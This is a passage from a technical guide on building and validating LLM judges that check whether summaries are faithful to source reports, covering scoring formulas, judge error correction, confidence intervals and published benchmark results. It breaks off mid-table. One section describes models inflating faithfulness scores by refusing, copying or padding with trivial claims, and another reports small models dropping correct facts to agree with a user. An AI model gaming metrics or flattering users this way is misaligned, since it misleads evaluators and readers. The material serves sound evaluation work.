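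Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, wrote instructions based on how people answer true-or-false questions in a reading exam. The model first splits a claim into atomic facts and then asks up to four questions about each one:

1. Does the document mention the subject and object of the claim?
2. Does it explicitly support the way the claim describes them?
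3. Does it explicitly support the relation between them?
4. Can a reader infer whatever remains unverified?

In their example, a document states that ice can change into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa", and the claim is that vapour can change into ice. The document mentions both substances but never directly links vapour to ice, so a judge that stopped at the third question would reject the claim. With the fourth question, the judge reverses both changes and accepts the claim. The same steps would work for "Three quarters of the participants with jobs worked full time", which a judge can confirm from the job-training passage only by dividing one number by another.

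These instructions cut the number of tokens by more than 80 percent compared with letting the model reason freely, and set a new record on one of two benchmarks. Ye and colleagues left government reports out of that benchmark because they could not obtain the versions used in the original study, so the record covers only news and dialogue. They also trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to follow the steps, first on a large model's reasoning and then on pairs that matched its own wrong answers with the large model's right ones. The method returns only true or false, so a builder who needs three verdicts would have to add a fifth question about whether the report conflicts with the claim or merely fails to support it.

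Splitting claims does not always make the judge much more accurate. In the MiniCheck paper, having GPT-4 split each claim before it was checked doubled the cost and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### A judge that sees labelled answers

Models often make similar mistakes when they summarize the same text. If annotators have marked "did significantly better on health insurance" as unfaithful in one summary of the job-training report, a judge given that annotation should detect the same mistake in another summary.

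FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues' method, uses this idea. They tested it on articles that each had ten summaries already labelled by people. The prompt for judging one summary included the other nine with their unfaithful words marked, along with the related passages in the article and a label for each problem. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent this way, compared with 68.8 percent with the best ordinary prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.9 to 79.5 percent.

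The judge improved with more labelled examples because it flagged many more of the unfaithful summaries, while wrongly flagging only slightly more of the faithful ones. With all nine examples, it flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. It was much less consistent on summaries whose only fault was added information that was true and harmless, passing 50 and flagging 34.

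FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking. It put six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 16 for an older leaderboard based on a small trained judge.

The method works only for sources that already have labelled summaries. It suits a benchmark with a fixed set of reports, but not a company that checks a new report every day. For a benchmark, annotators can label several summaries of each report once, and the judge can use those labels for every later model. A later model may make mistakes that none of the labelled summaries contain, so the builder should label a few of that model's summaries too.

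### Several judges together

A majority vote among judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of claims. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 10 percent. If all three are wrong on the same claims, for example because they overlook the same footnotes, the majority is still wrong on 20 percent.

Combining judges by majority vote has had mixed results. With FaithJudge's labelled examples, a majority vote of four models scored 80.2 percent, while the best of the four scored 84.0 percent alone. On some of Tamber and colleagues' other data, a vote did better than any single judge.

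Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, combines two decision models with a large general model. It scored 79.5 percent, about two percentage points more than either decision model alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0 percent and the large model alone scored 79.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only when two judges agree, so it correctly passed 2.7 points more of the supported claims than the large model did, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. This may suit an editor who wants fewer false alarms, but a benchmark that used such a judge would miss more of the models' errors.

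Combining judges can also save money. GauntletScore uses the large model only if the two cheaper ones do not both confidently accept a claim. The cheaper models both confidently accepted 20 percent of claims and were right on 98.7 percent of those. Hobbs and Hinson also describe RAIM, a panel of ten small open models that came within about three points of a leading large model at roughly one sixty-fourth of the price.

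A benchmark may use several judges to reduce the effect of any one judge favouring its own maker's models. The first version of FACTS Grounding used one judge each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Thomson* (2026) reports a FACTS score given by newer judge models from the same three companies. Scores from different sets of judges are not directly comparable, because a stricter set lowers every model's score.

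### Finding the step where an error entered

Agents often assemble a report in several steps. One might summarize each chapter of the job-training report, a second merge the summaries, and a third write a briefing from the merged text. If the briefing states that childcare support contributed to the difference in employment, a judge can compare it with the report and find that the evaluators wrote only "may have contributed", but this comparison doesn't show which agent dropped the qualifier.

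VeriTrail, a method by Metropolitansky and Larson, works backwards from the finished text.

1. A language model selects sentences that bear on the claim from the texts that went directly into the last step.
2. It decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim.
3. It repeats the check on the texts from which those texts came, and continues back to the original source.
4. If the final verdict is negative, VeriTrail looks for the last texts that still supported the claim. The error probably entered when a model wrote them.

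In the example, the merged text and the chapter summary both support the claim about childcare, but the chapter does not. The first agent therefore introduced the error, and its instructions need to change. If the merged text had not supported the claim, the error would have come from the agent that wrote the briefing.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. The table gives balanced accuracy.

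| Method | Book summaries | News answers |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping at the first negative verdict | 84.6% | 83.0% |
| Retrieved passages with GPT-4o | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| MiniCheck, seven billion parameters | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Full text with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.8% | 57.6% |

VeriTrail also used GPT-4o, so the comparison with retrieved passages is the fairest. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and current models would probably do better with the full text.

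VeriTrail's user decides how many negative verdicts in a row end the search. When it stopped at the first one, it caught 86.5 percent of the unsupported claims in the book summaries, but only 44 percent of the claims it flagged were unsupported. When it stopped after three in a row, 76 percent of the claims it flagged were unsupported, but it caught 70.8 percent of the unsupported claims.

A team that builds reports with agents should save every intermediate text from the start, because without them it can't trace an error to the step that introduced it. If one model writes a summary straight from the report, an ordinary judge is enough, because only one step could have introduced the error.

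### Collections for testing judges

LLM-AggreFact, the test behind the public ranking, pools data sets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten data sets. It now has eleven, with 29,320 test claims about news articles, interviews, meetings, Wikipedia pages and search results. The ranking uses the unweighted average of the eleven balanced accuracies, so the smallest set, with 358 claims, counts as much as the largest, with 16,371.

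An average can hide large differences between test sets. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results for the larger MiniCheck that range from 59.2 to 88.0 percent across sets. The lowest is for ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, on which the leading systems of November 2026 still score about 60 percent. These judges differ widely in design, so faulty labels or missing evidence may partly explain why they all score similarly low.

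Rao and Callison-Burch examined what a judge has to do to get these claims right. They had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on about 30,000 claims from the development set and then classified the explanations. Most described finding a passage that matched the claim, and some claims repeated a sentence of the document word for word. Step-by-step checking was rare, accounting for about 0.9 percent even in the data set where it was most common. They had discarded the one-fifth of claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which probably removed many difficult ones, so the full test may be somewhat harder than their analysis suggests.

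*FaithBench*, the source of the labelled summaries in the FaithJudge experiment, deliberately contains difficult cases. To build it, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran five automatic detectors on summaries by ten models. They kept the articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, and had people label the summaries of those articles. The detectors they then tested all had a balanced accuracy near 50 percent, and the best reached 58 percent.

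Testing detectors only on summaries they disagree about lowers their scores by itself. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they check 1,000 summaries, agree on 800 and are right about 760 of those. They disagree on the other 200, and each is right about 100. Each detector is 86 percent accurate overall but would score 50 percent on a test made only of the disagreements. The same thing happens with five detectors, though the result is less exact.

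The summaries were also hard for judges that were not used to select them. Three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50 and 55 percent. FaithBench is therefore useful for comparing judges on difficult cases, but judges make far more errors on it than they would on ordinary summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for all summaries.

The treatment of borderline cases also affects a judge's score. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as unfaithful and harmless additions as faithful, and GPT-4o scored 56.3 percent. Tamber and colleagues left out both groups and used a slightly larger version of the data, and GPT-4o scored 62.5 percent with a similar prompt.

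### From news summaries to technical reports

A judge that does well on news may do badly on research. The larger MiniCheck scored 77.4 percent on LLM-AggreFact, but *ThinknCheck* reports that it scored 50.0 percent on the biomedical claims in SciFact. A judge would get that score by giving every claim the same verdict. The small reasoning model's score also fell, from 78.1 percent on LLM-AggreFact to 64.7 percent on SciFact.

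Two examples show why. If a news summary says a fire injured two people and the article says three, a judge can find the sentence about the fire and compare the numbers. But to reject the claim that employed participants were more likely than employed controls to work full time, a judge has to calculate the share of employed people in each group who worked full time, because the job-training report doesn't give those shares.

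Suppose a judge is right on 95 percent of claims that can be checked against one sentence of the source, and on 60 percent of claims that need a calculation or a note elsewhere in the source. If 90 percent of the claims in a news collection are the easy kind, the judge will score 91.5 percent there. If only 40 percent of the claims about a technical report are easy, the same judge will score 74 percent.

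The same judge can also err in different directions on different datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small judge and sorted its mistakes by type. The most common mistake on LLM-AggreFact was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document, while on SciFact it was rejecting a claim because the abstract did not spell out every part. A judge like this would overstate models' faithfulness when they summarize news and understate it when they summarize research.

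Training a judge on text from the field where it will be used can improve its accuracy, though the gain may be much smaller on other datasets from that field. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained the larger MiniCheck model on financial claims. The model's accuracy on new claims from the same collection rose from 71.7 to 86.7 percent, but on another set of financial claims it rose only from 58.6 to 62.6 percent.

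### Validating a judge on one's own reports

Because published scores transfer poorly, a builder should test the judge on labelled claims from the reports it will have to check. The sample should include a set number of each type of claim, such as exact figures, hedged findings, subgroup results, causal claims and claims that depend on an appendix. Niwa and colleagues found that all six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones, and that the overall scores did not show this.

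The builder can use half the sample to choose the prompt and threshold, and keep the other half for a single final test. Hobbs and Hinson did something similar on a larger scale, fixing every setting before they ran any test claims.

The final test should report two rates. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of faithful claims that it passes. Some papers treat "supported" as the positive result, which swaps the two names, so it is worth checking the definition. Here is an invented result for 200 claims:

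| Gold label | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Contradicted or not settled | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, and specificity is 108 out of 120, or 90 percent. Suppose that 40 of the 80 unfaithful claims have a wrong number, and the judge caught 38 of them, while the other 40 have lost a hedge or condition, and the judge caught 22. The judge then catches 95 percent of the wrong numbers but only 55 percent of the lost qualifiers. With only 40 claims in the group, the true rate for qualifiers could be from about 38 to 71 percent, so a builder who cares about qualifiers should label more of these claims.

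An editor cannot work out from these rates alone how far to trust a flag. If 100 of 1,000 claims in everyday use are unfaithful, this judge will correctly flag 75 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 faithful ones, so more than half of its flags will be false alarms. A builder also needs both rates to correct a model's score for the judge's mistakes.

If the benchmark has three verdicts, the builder should also count how often the judge confuses contradicted claims with unsettled ones, because sensitivity and specificity don't measure this.

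Rewording tests show whether the judge responds to meaning or to wording. In the long-document stress test, several older metrics responded to wording. If a claim reads "Employment was 48 percent among participants", a builder might add the paraphrase "Just under half of the people on the programme had work", which should get the same verdict. The builder might also add "Employment was 52 percent among participants", which should get a different one. A person has to confirm that each paraphrase keeps the meaning. If the judge also sees the sentences around a claim, the builder should test the judge with and without those sentences. In the tests by Niwa and colleagues, adding the question and the full answer made all four open models less accurate.

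A judge may also favour whichever verdict its instructions list first. To test this, the builder can run the sample once with "supported" listed first and once with it listed last. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the builder should also run the same prompt twice. If 4 verdicts in 100 change when the same prompt is repeated and 15 change when the order is reversed, the order matters. The builder can then rewrite the prompt, or run both orders and send the claims with conflicting verdicts to a person.

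The last check is whether the judge favours models from its own family. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's answers, and none ranked itself first. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 31 faulty answers among its own and 29 among o3-mini's, while the other two judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first. That is reassuring, but rankings can miss a small bias. A judge that passes more of its own family's claims isn't necessarily biased either, because those claims may be more faithful.

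The builder can use human labels to tell which of the two explanations is right. Suppose the judge misses 20 of 80 unfaithful claims by other companies' models and 36 of 80 by models from its own family, and the two groups contain similar kinds of error. The judge is then too lenient towards its own family, and the builder should use a judge from a company whose models are not in the test. Companies update their models, so the builder should record the judge's exact version and test it on the labelled sample again whenever the version changes.

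## Turning verdicts into a score

The same set of verdicts can give very different scores, because each formula rewards something different.

| Score | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share supported | Supported claims ÷ checked claims | Careful claims, but also easy ones |
| Share of fully faithful answers | Answers with no unsupported claim ÷ all answers | Freedom from error, but also brevity |
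| Accuracy | Correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | Getting the most common verdict right |
| Balanced accuracy | Average, over the gold labels, of the share of claims judged correctly | Recognizing every verdict, including rare ones |
| Coverage | Points of the report that the answer includes ÷ points it should include | Completeness, but also length |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy belong to classification tests, and the others to writing tests. The unsupported rate is 100 percent minus the share supported.

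Suppose a classification test has 70 supported claims, 20 contradicted ones and 10 that the report does not settle. A system that judges 63, 12 and 3 of them correctly, respectively, has an accuracy of 78 percent. Its balanced accuracy is only 60 percent, the average of its accuracies on the three kinds of claim (90, 60 and 30 percent). A system that always answers "supported" has an accuracy of 70 percent and a balanced accuracy of 33 percent.

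To measure coverage, someone has to list the points that a good answer would include. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, give each point a weight *w* for its importance and a score *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1 for absent, partial or full coverage:

coverage = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*)

For the job-training report, the points might be the difference in employment (weight 3), the difference in full-time work (2), the lack of a clear difference in insurance (2) and the possible role of childcare (1). If a summary covers employment fully, gives the insurance figures without the p-value and omits the other two points, it scores (3 + 1) / 8, or 50 percent, even though every claim in it may be faithful.

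### The effect of length

If each claim has an independent 95 percent chance of being supported by the report, an answer with 10 claims is fully faithful 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with 20 claims only 36 percent of the time. For the longer answers to be fully faithful as often as the shorter ones, each claim would need about a 97.5 percent chance of being supported. In practice errors cluster, so the share of fully faithful answers falls less steeply as answers get longer.

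The all-or-nothing score is useful when one mistake spoils the whole text, as in a briefing that goes straight to a minister. The share of supported claims is more useful to an editor who will check the text anyway and wants to know how much needs fixing.

Builders also have to choose between averaging the rates for each summary and pooling all the claims. If one summary has 5 claims and another has 45, and each contains one unsupported claim, the average unsupported rate is 11 percent but the pooled rate is 4 percent. Averaging gives each summary equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to summaries with more claims.

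### Which claims count

Chen and colleagues tested programs that search the web and write long reports with links. They calculated two scores from the same verdicts:

citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a link

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

If a text makes ten claims, links four of them and gets those four right, its citation faithfulness is 100 percent and its claim groundedness is 40 percent. The table shows the scores for first drafts on 65 questions about AI research.

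| System | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 82.6% | 51.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 80.3% | 41.4% |
| DR Tulu | 79.0% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 75.3% | 64.8% |

On one of the three question sets, Perplexity's system came last on citation faithfulness and first on claim groundedness. The ratio of the two scores suggests that it gave links for about 86 percent of its claims, while OpenAI's did so for about half. On another set, Perplexity's system came first on both scores. Some of the claims marked as unsupported may have had support, because the judge read a small model's summaries of the linked pages.

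When Chen and colleagues asked Perplexity's system to reflect on its draft and revise it, 68 percent of the new versions had no links. Citation faithfulness for those versions is zero divided by zero. The average fell by 56 to 67 points, so Chen and colleagues seem to have counted them as zero. Leaving them out would have hidden most of the drop. A builder needs to decide how to score such reports before running the test.

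When there is only one source report, a judge can check every claim, whether or not it has a page reference. The main score should therefore be the share of all claims that the report supports, and a separate score can measure whether the page references are correct.

Partial support raises a similar problem. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a judge score each pair of a claim and its cited source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They reported the average score and the share of pairs with full support. The average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, so readers can calculate the shares with partial support and no support from those two figures.

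| System | Full support | Partial support | No support | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 0.49 |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 0.42 |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 0.46 |

OpenAI's system has the most claims with full support, Qwen's has the best average, and Gemini's has the fewest claims with no support. Any of the three could fairly be ranked first, depending on the measure. The systems date from the summer of 2025, but the same thing can happen under any scoring scheme with a middle category.

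### Separating the source of a claim from its correctness

The rate of unsupported claims does not distinguish a model that misreads the report from one that adds background knowledge. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) separates these cases by giving every claim two labels. In that study, open models received a short brief of computed facts about a neighbourhood, such as its population and number of shops, and answered questions about the place. One label records whether a claim came from the brief or from outside it, and the other records whether the claim is correct. The table applies these labels to the job-training report.

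| Claim | Source | Correct? | Perez's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment was 48 percent among participants. | Report | Yes | Brief-true |
| Employment was 52 percent among participants. | Report | No | Brief-false |
| Many Americans get health insurance through an employer. | Outside | Yes | Recall |
| The programme cost 3,000 dollars per participant. | Outside | No | Hallucination |

Claims are judged against the brief, even if outside knowledge conflicts with it. "Hallucination" also includes claims from outside the brief that nobody can verify, such as the one about cost.

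Suppose the report supports 70 of 100 claims by each of two models. Model A's other claims are 10 misreadings, 15 true additions and 5 false ones. Model B's are 28 misreadings, one true addition and one false one. Both models have an unsupported rate of 30 percent, but 10 of the 80 claims Model A drew from the report are misreadings, compared with 28 of 98 for Model B. An editor could tell Model A to leave out background knowledge, but would need to check Model B's claims much more closely.

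Perez also tested whether models abandon the brief when a user contradicts it. The brief for a Chicago neighbourhood listed no supermarket, and in the last question the user praised the area's supermarkets. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly said in earlier answers that there were none, but accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. Across three cities, Gemma-3-12B scored 4 out of 30 for resisting such statements and Gemma-4-12B scored about 23. A score based only on ordinary summaries would not show this difference.

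The finer labels are harder to apply. A human annotator and the judge, Claude Fable 5.1, agreed on 85 percent of 2,203 claims when they used all four categories, and on 92 percent when Perez merged the categories into acceptable claims and errors. Many disagreements were about whether a cautious general statement came from the brief or from memory.

### Raising a score without being more faithful

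A model can raise its share of supported claims by writing less, copying the report or adding claims that are almost certain to be right.

| Behaviour | Effect on the share supported | Figure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or saying very little | Few claims, so few errors | Coverage, and the share of requests answered |
| Copying | Nearly every claim matches the report | Share of the text in long word-for-word matches |
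| Padding with easy claims | More supported claims in the denominator | Unsupported claims per answer, and a measure of repetition |

A summary can be faithful but almost useless, such as "The report evaluates a job-training programme." An outright refusal contains no claims, so a formula that skips it leaves the model's score unchanged. Builders can publish the refusal rate next to the score or count refusals as failures, as FACTS Grounding does with answers that do not meet the request.

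Copying is harder to judge, because quoting a definition or recommendation exactly can be the best choice. But a model that pastes in the executive summary gets high faithfulness and high coverage without summarizing anything. A program can measure the share of the answer made up of runs of, say, ten or more words that also appear in the report. Copying does not always help. The smallest models in Perez's test often recited the brief's fields one after another, but they also attached numbers to the wrong fields.

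If 2 of the 10 claims in a summary are unsupported, adding ten trivial, supported claims halves the unsupported rate but leaves both unsupported claims in place. *Core* (2024) gives the extreme example of a biography that gets a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Its remedy is to count only informative claims that differ from one another. Fan and colleagues instead had a judge compare pairs of paragraphs and rate repetition from 0 to 4, where 4 means none. Gemini's reports, the longest, averaged 3.15, and Perplexity's, the shortest, averaged 3.71.

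Phrases that add no content may also change an automatic judge's scores. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a test that adds phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries and compares the scores before and after. Someone building a new judge can run the same test on it in an afternoon.

Coverage, by contrast, favors longer texts because they have room for more points. Chen and colleagues suspect that Perplexity's system led on coverage partly because its reports averaged about 9,500 tokens, roughly twice as many as the others'. Publishing the average length with both scores lets readers allow for this.

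### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The share of claims that a judge flags is usually not the true unsupported rate. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and flags 8 percent of a model's claims. If *r* is the true unsupported rate and *f* the flagged share, then

*f* = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

because the judge flags some of the unfaithful claims correctly and some of the faithful ones by mistake. Solving for *r* gives

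*r* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04

Out of 1,000 claims, 40 are unfaithful, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 faithful claims, so 60 percent of its 80 flags are false alarms. The judge flags 8 percent of all claims, twice the true unfaithful rate of 4 percent.

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. It works only if the judge flags unfaithful claims at a higher rate than faithful ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge overstates the unsupported rate when the true rate is below 20 percent and understates it when the true rate is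 above 20 percent. Their formulas treat a correct answer as the positive result, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped relative to this section.

The correction adds uncertainty because the builder can only estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge checked 2,000 claims, and the builder measured its sensitivity on 100 unfaithful claims and its specificity on 200 faithful ones. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95 percent interval of 0 to about 8 percent for the true rate of unfaithful claims. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, since nearly all the claims are faithful and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Their approximate rule for dividing the labelling work would have the builder label almost six faithful claims for every unfaithful one.

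People could instead label 300 of the model's claims directly. At a true rate of 4 percent, that would give an interval of about plus or minus 2 percentage points, which is narrower than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven judges comparing chatbot answers gave a more precise result than using the same labels directly, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test. A corrected judge is therefore most useful when it is very accurate or when one set of labels can be used for many models.

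Using one set of labels for many models is risky, though, because some models' errors may be harder for a judge to detect. Suppose 10 percent of Model A's claims and 12 percent of Model B's are unsupported. The judge catches 80 percent of A's errors but only 50 percent of B's, which are subtler, and its specificity is 95 percent for both. It flags 12.5 percent of A's claims and 10.4 percent of B's. If the builder corrects both figures with A's sensitivity, the corrected rates are 10 percent for A and about 7 percent for B, so B wrongly appears more faithful.

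In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions using real data. A shared correction put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that made the result look certain. Fiedler measured each judge with an index, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. As a judge, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The correction divides by this index, so a low value magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler recommends checking the index for each model before relying on a shared correction.

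### How uncertain a score is

Even with perfect verdicts, a score depends on which claims the builder happened to choose. Suppose a benchmark has 240 claims and a system judges half of them correctly. If the claims are independent, the 95 percent interval is

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 240) = 50% ± 6.3 points

Claims about the same report are rarely independent. If a PDF converter damages the main results table, every claim that relies on it may fail. The within-report correlation, ρ, is 0 if claims from one report are no more alike than claims from different reports, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With *m* claims from each report, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For 20 claims from each of 12 reports and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.4, so the margin grows from about 6 to about 9 points, and the 240 claims carry as much information as 123 independent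 ones. With so few reports, 9 points still slightly understates the margin.

Adding reports reduces this uncertainty more than adding claims about the same reports. Doubling the number of claims about each of the 12 reports to 40 would cut the margin from 8.8 to 7.7 points, while doubling the number of reports to 24, with 20 claims about each, would cut it to 6.2.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error (the figure that the formula multiplies by 1.96) on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10 percent. *evalci* (2026) is free software for these calculations, created in response to the common practice of publishing scores without any margin. Published margins can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition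 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* reports that 38.1 percent of 412 claims in AI companies' and evaluators' documents were well supported, with an interval from 33.5 to 42.8 percent. That is almost exactly the interval for 412 independent claims, but the claims came from only 92 documents, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

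A builder can avoid the formulas by resampling whole reports. A program draws 12 reports at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score using all the claims in the reports it drew. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this method with the correction for judge error. Its program redraws 82 papers and varies the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, so the interval reflects uncertainty about both the sample of papers and the judge's accuracy.

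A model may also write a different summary on every run of a writing test. The mix of categories in Llama-3.2-1B's answers about Paris varied by 17 percentage points between Perez's otherwise identical runs. Averaging several runs for each report reduces this variation, but the builder should not count those runs as extra reports.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose two systems judge the same 240 claims, and System A gets 130 right and System B gets 116. This gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst systems that Abdurahaman and colleagues tested. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 8.9 if we treat the two scores as independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

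A paired comparison compares two systems claim by claim, since both were tested on the same claims. Suppose both were right on 106 claims, both were wrong on 100, A alone was right on 24, and B alone was right on 10. Only the last 34 claims help show which system is better. A leads by 5.8 points, and the margin of error calculated from the per-claim differences is only 4.7 points. The interval therefore runs from about 1 to 10.5 points, so A is probably better. Miller explains that pairing helps whenever two systems tend to do badly on the same questions, which is usually the case. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

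The grouping by report still matters, because if 12 of the claims that only A got right concern the same report, A may simply be good at that report. The builder should add up the differences within each report before calculating the margin.

In a writing test, the models write different claims, so the builder has to pair results by report. If both models summarize the same 100 reports, the builder subtracts one model's unsupported rate from the other's for each report and calculates the margin from the 100 differences. Chen and colleagues used this kind of test, pairing results by question, to check that revision had made the reports worse.

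### Weighting errors by consequence

The formulas so far count a wrong page total as heavily as a false claim about health insurance. A builder can give each claim a weight *w* and set *u* to 1 if the claim is unsupported and 0 otherwise:

weighted unsupported rate = (*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*)

Suppose two summaries of the job-training report make the same ten claims. The claims about insurance and childcare have a weight of 5 because they could change a funding decision, and the other eight have a weight of 1. The first summary gets only the insurance claim wrong, and the second gets two of the lower-weight claims wrong. The first has an unweighted error rate of 10 percent and a weighted rate of 28 percent (5 out of 18), while the second has an unweighted rate of 20 percent and a weighted rate of 11 percent (2 out of 18).

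Chen and colleagues give negative weights to content that a text should not include, such as misinformation. Including it lowers the coverage score, which can fall below zero. Their judge sometimes gave such a point full marks because the text had avoided the bad content. This wrongly penalized the text for leaving it out, so they added a reminder to the judge's instructions.

Weights depend on judgement, so someone who sets them after seeing the results can choose which model wins. The builder should fix them in advance, preferably by type of claim so that they also apply to claims no model has written yet. Heavy weights also make a score less certain, because a few claims largely determine it. In the example, the ten claims carry about as much information as six equally weighted ones. Publishing the numbers of minor and serious errors separately lets readers apply their own weights.

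### What a published score should state

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the score and compare it with other scores. The entries below are invented and continue the example of the judge that flags 8 percent of claims.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources | 100 evaluation reports, with the date of each saved file |
| Claims | 2,000 claims from one summary per report, with the extractor's version and the share of sentences it dropped |
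| Formula | Contradicted and unsettled claims ÷ all checked claims, pooled over reports |
| Judge | Exact model and prompt; sensitivity 80% on 100 claims, specificity 95% on 200 |
| Result | 8% flagged, 4% after correction |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0 to 8%, allowing for claims grouped by report and for the judge's error rates |
| Kinds of error | Contradicted and unsettled claims separately, and the number of serious errors |
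| Companion figures | Coverage, average length, refusals, share of copied text and unsupported claims per summary |
| Comparisons | Difference from each other model on the same reports, with its own interval |

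## What models have scored, and why benchmarks disagree

Public faithfulness scores come from tests with very different designs, and one model can fail 31 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 14 percent on another. The results below come from tests in which models write text, so they aren't comparable with the 48 to 54 percent accuracy in RAND's classification test. Most cover models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models have since been released.

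### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding contains 1,719 requests, each with a document about a subject such as finance, medicine or law. The requests ask a model to answer a question about the document, summarize it or rewrite it. The people who wrote the requests were told to avoid any that need expert knowledge or mathematical or logical reasoning, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can use the job-training report's tables to work out what share of employed people worked full time.

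The two judges first compare the answer with the document and then decide whether it properly addresses the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that answer, but the answer fails the second step because it gives no reasons. The published score is the average of the two judges' scores.

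The table shows results for ten of the 15 models in version 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December. The margins are 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% ± 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
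| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% ± 3.0 |

Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro still led the FACTS suite with 68.8 percent, because that figure also averages in tests of image questions, memory and web search. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported in March 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the suite with 67.7 percent. For choosing a model to summarize reports, the document score is a better guide than the suite average.

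### How new judges lowered the scores

Version 2 kept the requests and documents of version 1 but changed the judges and their instructions. Cheng and colleagues tested the old and new judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. Their percentages imply the following counts.

| Judge | Used in | Good answers passed (of 252) | Faulty answers caught (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 249 | 10 |
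| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 223 | 20 |
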